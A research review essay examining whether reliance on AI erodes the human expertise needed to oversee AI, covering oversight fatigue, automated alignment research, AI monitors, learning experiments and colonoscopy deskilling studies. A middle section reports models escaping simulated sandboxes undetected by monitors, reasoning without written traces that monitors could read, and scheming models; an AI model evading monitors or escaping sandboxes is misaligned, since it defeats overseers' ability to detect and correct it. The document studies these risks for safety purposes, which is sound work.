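The main argument for unaided competence is that people need it to supervise AI, but supervising AI erodes it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent works through many steps and asks its user to approve some of them. To judge a step, the user has to know the task well, remember what the agent has already done and anticipate the step's consequences. But the agent removes the practice that kept this knowledge fresh, as automation did for Bainbridge's plant operators, and it produces plans and logs faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's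 plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Developers also train models on users' approvals, which could make matters worse. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will put even less thought into the next approval. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

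Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns tiredness and inattention rather than lost skill. A reviewer who misses an error after a long afternoon of approving requests might catch it the next morning, and shorter shifts would help. If a reviewer no longer knows what a sound scoring script looks like, they need practice, and the paper recommends regularly doing the underlying task without AI. Its evidence of lasting skill loss comes from other fields and from self-reports, so it is suggestive at best for safety staff. Studies of doctors and pilots test more directly whether skills are lost.

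Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it runs. That explains why overseeing agents is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. The second reason, that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up, seems stronger, because habits that suit this year's models may not suit next year's.

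A related argument is that someone who signs off an evaluation they could not explain adds no check. This is a reason for an organisation to have some people who understand the work, but not to require that understanding of everyone who signs. Large organisations have always relied on signatures from people who could not do the work themselves. A hospital director can approve the purchase of a scanner without being able to design one, because the director can ask somebody who understands scanners and has no stake in the sale. This arrangement fails if every possible adviser repeats the same AI assistant's explanation. Setting a minimum level of human understanding of AI research, as some have proposed, is one way to guarantee that some people do understand the work.

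### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Even people who understand the work may miss its most important errors. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research meant to keep the next generation of AI safe. This research informs an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents themselves are not scheming.

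Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as evaluations of honesty, and have to judge how much the results reveal about the risk of catastrophe. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors left in that work tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher probably wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model. Later agents may rely on arguments that no human can follow. In most sciences further experiments would expose such errors, but here people might discover them only after a company had deployed a dangerous model.

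The assessment can also go wrong when every individual result is sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher begins with a 20% probability that a model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds:

ten independent papers: 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%

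ten papers worth only one: 1 to 4 becomes 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%

The second line is the extreme case in which all ten papers depend on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and training data. Agents can also write far more papers than a person could compare.

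This argument only partly supports maintaining people's skills. If human judgement is flawed on these tasks, reviewers who had never used AI would miss many of the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues think better selection and training of human judges would help but probably not be enough. They are more hopeful about methods such as splitting a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check. Some of those smaller judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, would still be difficult, so the methods would still need competent people.

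### Losing control of AI that behaves well

An organisation could also lose practical control of its work even if the AI doesn't misbehave. Barrett and colleagues describe how a team might start by using AI for code review, routine tests and documentation. When the AI does well, the team checks it less and gives it tasks that senior engineers used to do, until it writes most of the new software or runs much of the research. Control requires knowing what state a system is in and being able to intervene when it strays from its task. People who no longer understand the system can't do either, even if the AI is trying to help. One employee quoted by Anthropic said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

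Barrett and colleagues call this outcome highly plausible where oversight is weak. They were six reviewers who each spent about one day a week on the project for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They base this judgement on how organisations in other industries have drifted, and do not show that DeepMind has drifted.

Their examples show that ordinary mistakes can cause severe harm, but also that people who write their own code can lose control of it. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. Both failures happened before companies handed much of their programming to agents.

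### Why the loss might not matter

AI tools are unlikely to disappear, and an organisation that fears an outage can pay two providers and keep an open model in reserve, which may be cheaper than having staff practise without AI. These backups work well for outages, and the open model can also be used at secure sites with enough computing power to run it. Backups are less useful when staff suspect a fault in the assistant, because the reserve model may miss similar problems, and they don't help someone who has to answer a regulator's questions alone.

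People can also relearn what they have forgotten, as one of the engineers in Anthropic's staff study expected to. Relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it the first time, so a short refresher course when the need arises might take less time overall than years of regular practice. This works only for skills people once had. A junior evaluator who never learned to debug an evaluation by hand would have to start from the beginning, perhaps with teachers who had stopped doing it themselves.

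The history of programming is a persuasive precedent for letting AI take over routine coding, but less so for letting it take over judgement. Programmers have given up low-level skills before without obvious harm. Few now write machine instructions by hand, because a program called a compiler translates their code, and languages that manage memory automatically have even removed a whole class of mistakes. Safety staff might likewise stop writing code and concentrate on deciding what to test. However, a compiler follows a written specification, so a few specialists can test it thoroughly on everyone's behalf. An AI agent that analyses the same experiment twice may do it in two different ways, and either could be subtly wrong. Programmers also stopped reading machine code after long experience showed that compilers were reliable, while safety staff are still trying to find out how far they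 can rely on AI.

Automated checks already catch things that skilled people miss. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, and those bugs were in code by engineers whom the company ranks among the best in the world. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record in October 2026 that an automated system met the company's goal of finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) at least as well as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. The company compared the system with bounties run between April and September on its safeguards against biological weapons. These results make it hard to argue that people should do such checks by hand. People still need to understand the checks, though, since the automated reviewer would have missed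 about two thirds of the bugs behind the website incidents.

The most far-reaching objection is that unaided performance is the wrong thing to measure. No one can read a billion tokens of transcript, so testing a person alone would measure their ability to do a job that will never exist. According to OpenAI's report on the July break-in, which Henry quotes, the system that now monitors its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, had it been running. On this view, an organisation should test the person and the AI together, because they do the overseeing together.

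### How far people can trust AI monitors

The case for testing staff only together with AI depends on how well the AI does its share. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced model monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and AISI warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) now reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

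A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

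Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, published a similar warning a day later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey also sees a growing need for forensic investigation when models misbehave. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

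Given these warnings, relying on a team whose human member adds little looks riskier, but a person working alone wouldn't necessarily do better. Someone reading a transcript can't see unwritten reasoning either, and nobody can inspect a model's internal activity without software. Staff need to be able to recognise when a monitor is likely to be wrong, which depends on knowing what it can't detect. A person might be able to do this without being able to build the monitor.

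### What the disagreement turns on

Whether people can relearn a skill in time depends on the emergency. Knight Capital had 45 minutes. The engineers with the crashing training jobs could perhaps have spent two or three days on them while machines sat idle. An evaluator preparing for a model's release may have weeks, enough to relearn a good deal. No one appears to have measured how quickly safety staff relearn skills, so the argument that they could catch up when necessary is untested.

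It also matters which AI would still be available. If staff can nearly always get a capable and independent model, they should practise with that model more than without AI. An organisation could test a model's independence by planting flaws and checking whether models from different developers miss the same ones.

In everyday oversight, a person's unaided score matters less than whether they catch what the AI misses. Suppose an AI reviewer alone finds 80% of planted flaws and a person alone finds 55%. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 0.20 × 0.45, or 9%, of the flaws. If the person finds only flaws that the AI also finds, together they will miss 20%, and the person adds nothing. Someone who learned the job from that same AI could come to miss more of the same flaws it does while still scoring 55% alone. A test of unaided skill would not detect this change, but comparing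 the team with the AI alone might.

The number of people who need the skill also matters. If a few specialists are enough, an organisation can set aside time for them to practise and let everyone else use agents freely. If every reviewer needs it, practice will take far more hours. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, so those hours would have to come from people who are already short of time.

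## Do people who learn with AI understand the subject once the AI is gone?

In most experiments so far, people who practised with AI did worse without it afterwards than people who practised on their own, although the gap ranged from large to too small to detect. Most experimenters tested people within an hour. The participants were programmers, students and paid volunteers, so this evidence about AI safety expertise is also indirect. Nearly all of it concerns people learning less than a comparison group, rather than losing skills they already had.

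### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

The study closest to technical safety work is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code). Trio lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. Evaluation code often has to do this, because sending thousands of questions to a model one at a time would be very slow.

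All the participants had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. Although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes them as mostly junior, 29 of the 52 had coded for at least seven years. This means many were experienced people learning something new, as safety staff often are.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a programmer can easily look up syntax.

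People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The standardised difference, *d*, was 0.738, so the gap was about three quarters of the typical spread between individuals. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI would have beaten about 77% of the AI group. But with only 26 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and by a standard approximation the true *d* could be from about 0.2 to 1.3.

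The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI, and had to fix them. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to wait for a function to finish, and the quiz tested the same ideas. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of errors people met, and they had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance. If they are right, an assistant that makes fewer mistakes would give its users less practice at finding them, which is the skill an evaluator needs when a scoring script goes wrong.

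The AI group did not gain much time in return. They took an average of about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. A modern coding agent would probably save more time than a 2024 chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents would reduce learning further, because users do even less of the work, but the trial did not test one.

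In the first pilot, 35% of the comparison group used AI despite being told not to. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did in the second pilot. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings, which makes the main result more trustworthy.

The trial shows a failure to learn but can't show a loss of knowledge, because nobody knew Trio at the start. The only quiz came minutes after the tasks, too soon to measure Trattner's transfer effect. After a month of working with Trio, people who had used AI might have caught up or fallen further behind.

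There is a little evidence on what happens over two days. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who did a programming task with AI and 26 who worked without it. The AI group scored higher on the task (89% against 69%) but lower on a quiz immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). After 48 hours the quiz scores were 39% and 52%, so the AI group had learned less but did not forget any faster. Immediately after the session, 22 of the 26 students who worked without AI accurately recalled a line of the code, compared with 14 of the 29 who used it. The recall question appeared in both quizzes, and answering it once may have helped students remember the line, so the results after two days might have been different without the first quiz.

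### Six ways of using the same assistant

Results varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in that group by how they used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
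| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33% on the quiz. The other half of the AI group, the 12 people in the last three rows, averaged 69%, about the same as the people who had no assistant. The people who kept asking the assistant to check and fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better than people who pasted it.

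People chose these patterns themselves, so the patterns may not explain the differences in quiz scores. Someone who already understood this style of programming could ask better questions and would also do better on the quiz. The 86% comes from just two people. The results justify testing whether asking for explanations protects learning, but they don't establish that it does. Even at face value, they give little sign that people learned more with the assistant than they would have alone.

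People may use AI for some tasks without learning to do them. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because consultants without technical training did data science with it but could not keep up that standard once they lost access. A policy specialist on a safety team who uses an agent to analyse evaluation results may be in the same position, which does no harm unless someone assumes that the specialist could check the analysis unaided.

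### Giving up sooner

A low score without AI can also mean that people didn't try as hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) separated low effort from poor understanding better than most studies by letting people skip a problem. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants recruited online, who were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly.

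In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of them had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answer to each one. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more (20% compared with 11%).

This experiment had a serious flaw in how it excluded participants. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to screen out people who could not do fractions. But people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. After all the exclusions, the AI group kept 185 of its 191 members and the comparison group only 120 of its 163. The comparison group had therefore lost many of its weakest members while the AI group kept many of its own, which would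 have produced a gap even if AI had no effect.

The second experiment fixed this with a short pretest that everyone took without help, and used only that pretest to decide who was able enough to include. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples that later disappeared, so both groups saw the screen change. This time the groups lost similar shares of their members, about 12% and 13%. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), but was still larger than chance would readily explain. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points and could have been due to chance.

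A third experiment used reading-comprehension questions and found bigger differences. People who had lost the assistant answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, against 89% and 1% in the comparison group. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so extra skipping could account for roughly half of the gap in correct answers in each of the three experiments. The real share is probably smaller, because some of the people who skipped would have got the problem wrong anyway.

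Liu and colleagues suggest that after a run of instant answers, ordinary effort feels slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the comparison group had more practice, having just done about a dozen problems themselves. Either way, it is very unlikely that anyone forgot how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The experiments show that people performed worse than the comparison group right after losing access to the AI, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

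One result from the second experiment looks like a decline but may not be one. Of the people with the assistant, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they did 11 points worse on the final problems than on the pretest, while the comparison group barely changed. However, the pretest had only easy one-step problems, and these people had chosen how to use the assistant. Those who used it for hints solved 76% of the final problems, about the same as people who never had it. Those who ignored it solved 89%, more than any other group, which suggests that the people who wanted help least were also the most able or the most motivated.

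The effect on effort may well be smaller for safety staff, who have stronger reasons to persist than volunteers who lose nothing by skipping a fraction problem. It could still matter for work that nobody checks. For example, a reviewer who is used to quick answers and loses the assistant halfway through a long transcript may stop reading sooner.

### When people choose whether to ask

At work, people decide when to ask an AI for help, and those who ask often differ from those who don't. To get around this problem, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used the price of help. They gave 124 adults puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone, then had a 20-minute middle phase, then worked alone again, all in one session of about an hour. In the middle phase, a random third could get no help, a third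 could buy it cheaply and a third at almost twice that price. The "AI" was only a button that revealed the correct position of one object.

Wu and colleagues measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, that rate rose by 1.95 for people with no help, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with help reducing learning, but the statistical evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help was significant only in a one-sided test that accepted a 10% risk of a false positive. In the last phase all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none and 87 for those who had had expensive help.

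All three groups got faster on average, so this shows people learning less rather than losing a skill. The result also suggests that having help available does little harm if people have some reason to try on their own first.

The gap is clearer when people are compared by whether they chose to ask for help, but the evidence is weaker. People who asked at least once managed 3.42 objects per minute in the last phase, against 3.86 for people who never asked. Part of that gap must arise because people who found the puzzles hard were more likely to ask. Wu and colleagues then used a statistical model to adjust for each person's starting ability. The number of requests did not predict improvement, but the share of time people spent working before they asked did, although only just. This is still an association, because people chose how long to wait.

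In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people played Othello with an AI assistant and then without it, and those who scored higher with it tended to score lower without it. The transcripts suggest a possible reason. Players who more often asked the assistant for the best move scored higher with it (a correlation of 0.375) and lower without it (−0.222). Players who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did no better with it, but scored higher without it (0.358). The assistant could always give the best move, so asking for it was a very good way to win the assisted round, but it gave players little reason to look at the board.

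The researchers picked two players as extreme cases. One opened with "where?!" and then sent "now?" four times, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This player narrowly won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, then averaged 24 in the two games without help. The other asked about general principles and never asked for a move. This player lost the assisted game badly with 19 discs, then averaged 36 without help.

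Overall, the Othello players who had used AI did no worse without it than people who had never had it. They averaged a quarter of a disc more per game, which is well within the range of chance. Those who explained their reasoning in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.78 discs more than the comparison group. The researchers measured earlier skill only crudely, so these players may have been more thoughtful to begin with. The unassisted games followed soon after the assisted one, so this study also doesn't show what people would have remembered a week later. Unlike the other results, though, it shows that practising with a very capable assistant doesn't always leave people worse at the task than those who never had one.

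### Months and years of use

The effects of using a chatbot for an hour are a poor guide to the effects of using one at work for a year. The largest study over a longer period is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which covers 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county over 30 months. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, but about 80% had started by June 2025, and the researchers asked them when they started. They compared how each student's marks changed after starting with how marks changed over the same months among students who never started. This method works if the two groups' marks would have changed by the same amount without AI, and their marks had been nearly identical before AI.

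Six months after students started using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18% of the average and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Exam marks fell by about 5% among students who reported using AI for no more than an hour a week, and by about 30% among those who reported using it for five hours or more. They fell more among the students with the best marks beforehand than among the weakest.

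Marks in the entrance exams for high school and college also fell, but more slowly. The average fall was about 7%, and it reached 24% for high school and 18% for college only among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. This difference in timing looks much more like students failing to learn new material than losing what they already knew. The monthly exams test recent lessons, which students had mostly studied after they began using AI. The entrance exams cover several years, so recent adopters had learned most of the material without AI and still did fairly well. The shortfall grows as students study more of the course with AI. If AI use had been erasing older knowledge, entrance exam marks should have dropped sooner.

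The size of the effect is a reason for some caution. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI cut students' total study time by only 5–6%, yet exam marks fell by 20%. They suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study and that students probably had AI do other work too. But some students may have lost interest in school, and so started using AI and stopped listening in class at about the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls this large were extremely rare among students who did not use AI, with only five cases. That is a fairly strong reply, but the survey relies on students to remember when they started using AI, so it can't settle the matter as a randomised trial could.

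The losses were concentrated among students who seem to have let AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without it. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes got about the same exam marks as non-users who spent as long. *The 50 percent problem*, an essay on the study, objects to treating this as good news about careful use, because those students gained nothing in the exams. The objection is fair, but a safety team that uses AI to get more work done would be content if its staff learned as much as they would without it, and a few students seem to have managed that.

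The penalty five months after starting also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by mid-2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted. Adults who have chosen their profession may adapt faster than teenagers with compulsory homework. But employees rarely sit closed-book exams, so a similar gap at work could go unnoticed for much longer.

American data support the same conclusion, though less directly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared the time students spent on two kinds of problem in ALEKS, an online platform for practising mathematics. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but they can't easily paste problems that involve moving a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school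 students and did not detectably change for ten-year-olds.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at a university placement test that some students sit under supervision. Among supervised students, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A group that would once have got 60% of word problems right would now get about 53%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. It is hard to think of anything except AI use during the test that would explain these opposite changes.

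This is still circumstantial evidence about learning. The platform did not record who used AI, the study times and test results came from different groups of students, and there was no fixed interval between practice and test. The study also compares successive years of students, so it suggests that later students learned less, not that individual students forgot what they had learned. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

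Only one of the longer studies reports that people got worse at something they could already do, rather than learning new material less well. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes how Rani and colleagues followed people for a month as they judged whether claims were true. Talking to an AI improved their judgements at the time, but their accuracy on new claims without it fell over the four weeks. That could be a real loss of skill at checking claims, which is close to what safety reviewers do. But the study had no comparison group. People who had never used the AI might have declined just as much, because they got bored or because the later claims were harder.

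### Why people misjudge what they have learned

People who learn less when they use AI could correct this by working unaided for a while, but they may not notice the problem. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who rely on AI may come to believe they understand more than they do. They draw on psychological research into the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they know how something works until they have to explain it. People constantly depend on what others know, and can easily mistake having access to an explanation for being able to give one. Messeri and Crockett did not test this on scientists using AI, but the same illusion should affect anyone who reads and accepts a fluent account of why an experiment failed.

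After the assisted round, Othello players who had the AI rated their success at 3.14 on a seven-point scale, against 2.01 for those without it. The higher rating was justified, since they had won nearly six more discs on average. After the unassisted games, their actual advantage had almost disappeared, but they still rated themselves higher, at 2.95 against 2.51. Some of their satisfaction from doing well with the AI may have carried over.

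People can also misjudge how much they have learned by how hard it felt. Strömberg and colleagues cite research in which students took the struggle of active learning as a sign that they were learning badly. An assistant that removes the struggle may therefore make people feel they have learned well. In a trial with Turkish high-school students, those who did worse after practising with AI did not think they had learned less.

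The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial are a counterexample. Those who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. They gave these answers just after the quiz, in which they had spent up to 25 minutes answering questions about Trio without help. The Othello player who had asked only "where?!" and "now?" also lowered their self-rating, from 6 to 1, after playing alone. Working unaided seems to correct at least some of the illusion, but people who never do so can judge themselves only by their assisted work.

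## Do people who were already experts lose skill after relying on AI?

The students and programmers in those experiments mostly learned less than they could have. Many senior safety staff learned their work before AI could do much of it, so they instead risk losing skills they already have. Researchers have looked for this loss in doctors who search for growths in the bowel. Studies of airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, are also relevant, but research on either group is only indirect evidence about safety staff.

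### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's performance is often measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can now analyze the video during the examination and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

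*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The clinics installed an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and it switched itself on or off depending on the date. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the period about three months before installation with those done without AI in the period about three months after. It leaves out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

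Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors were finding no adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

The doctors found the most dangerous growths about as often as before. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These findings are rare, though, so the study could easily have missed a real decline.

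A doctor who has done colonoscopies for 27 years is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the doctors were just searching less carefully, patients would still be worse off, but the doctors might recover quickly. Safety staff could easily develop the same habit when reading transcripts, because they also search long, mostly uneventful records for rare signs of trouble.

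### What else changed that winter

The Polish study compared clinics before and after they got AI, but it did not include similar clinics without AI over the same months. It therefore can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Trattner reaches the same conclusion.

At least one other thing changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the second figure leaves out those first 100 at each clinic. The doctors may have been rushed, or they may have swapped screening patients for others. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

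The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, but this can't explain much of the fall in the detection rate. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the rate by 6 points. The share of men rose, which should have raised the rate. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both age and sex. They could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

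The results on days with AI are a further reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than before they had AI, even though AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in randomised trials. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become worse at finding them even with help. If the patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain at least part of the fall on days without AI.

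The fall was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The falls ranged from less than one percentage point to about 12 across clinics, and the two clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls. Some of those high rates may have been luck, in which case they would have come down anyway.

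GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a much larger American study, which compared 42 veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI with 97 that did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them get worse at working without it. That can't explain the gain in the American study, because its comparison sites did not have the AI. But the study did not test whether doctors who had used AI got worse without it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, regards deskilling as an open question.

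In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but interpret it differently. They suggest that doctors with a reliable detector may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating.

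### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Two later studies found no clear loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. The other doctors showed no significant change.

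The Japanese doctors alternated between working with and without AI, as the Polish ones did, so their study challenges the Polish result fairly directly. But it had no group of doctors who never had AI, so three more years of experience could have improved everyone's detection and hidden a loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, notes that the team included developers of the AI system, yet calls the result the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim seems too strong. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.

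Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point to a different result from Japan, where the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. They think AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that these cancers were few and large, averaging about 2 centimetres, and that the patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured. This explanation is plausible, but the dispute is still relevant to safety reviews, because reviewers can find as many flaws as before while missing more of the serious ones.

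*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the AI was completely removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

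| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

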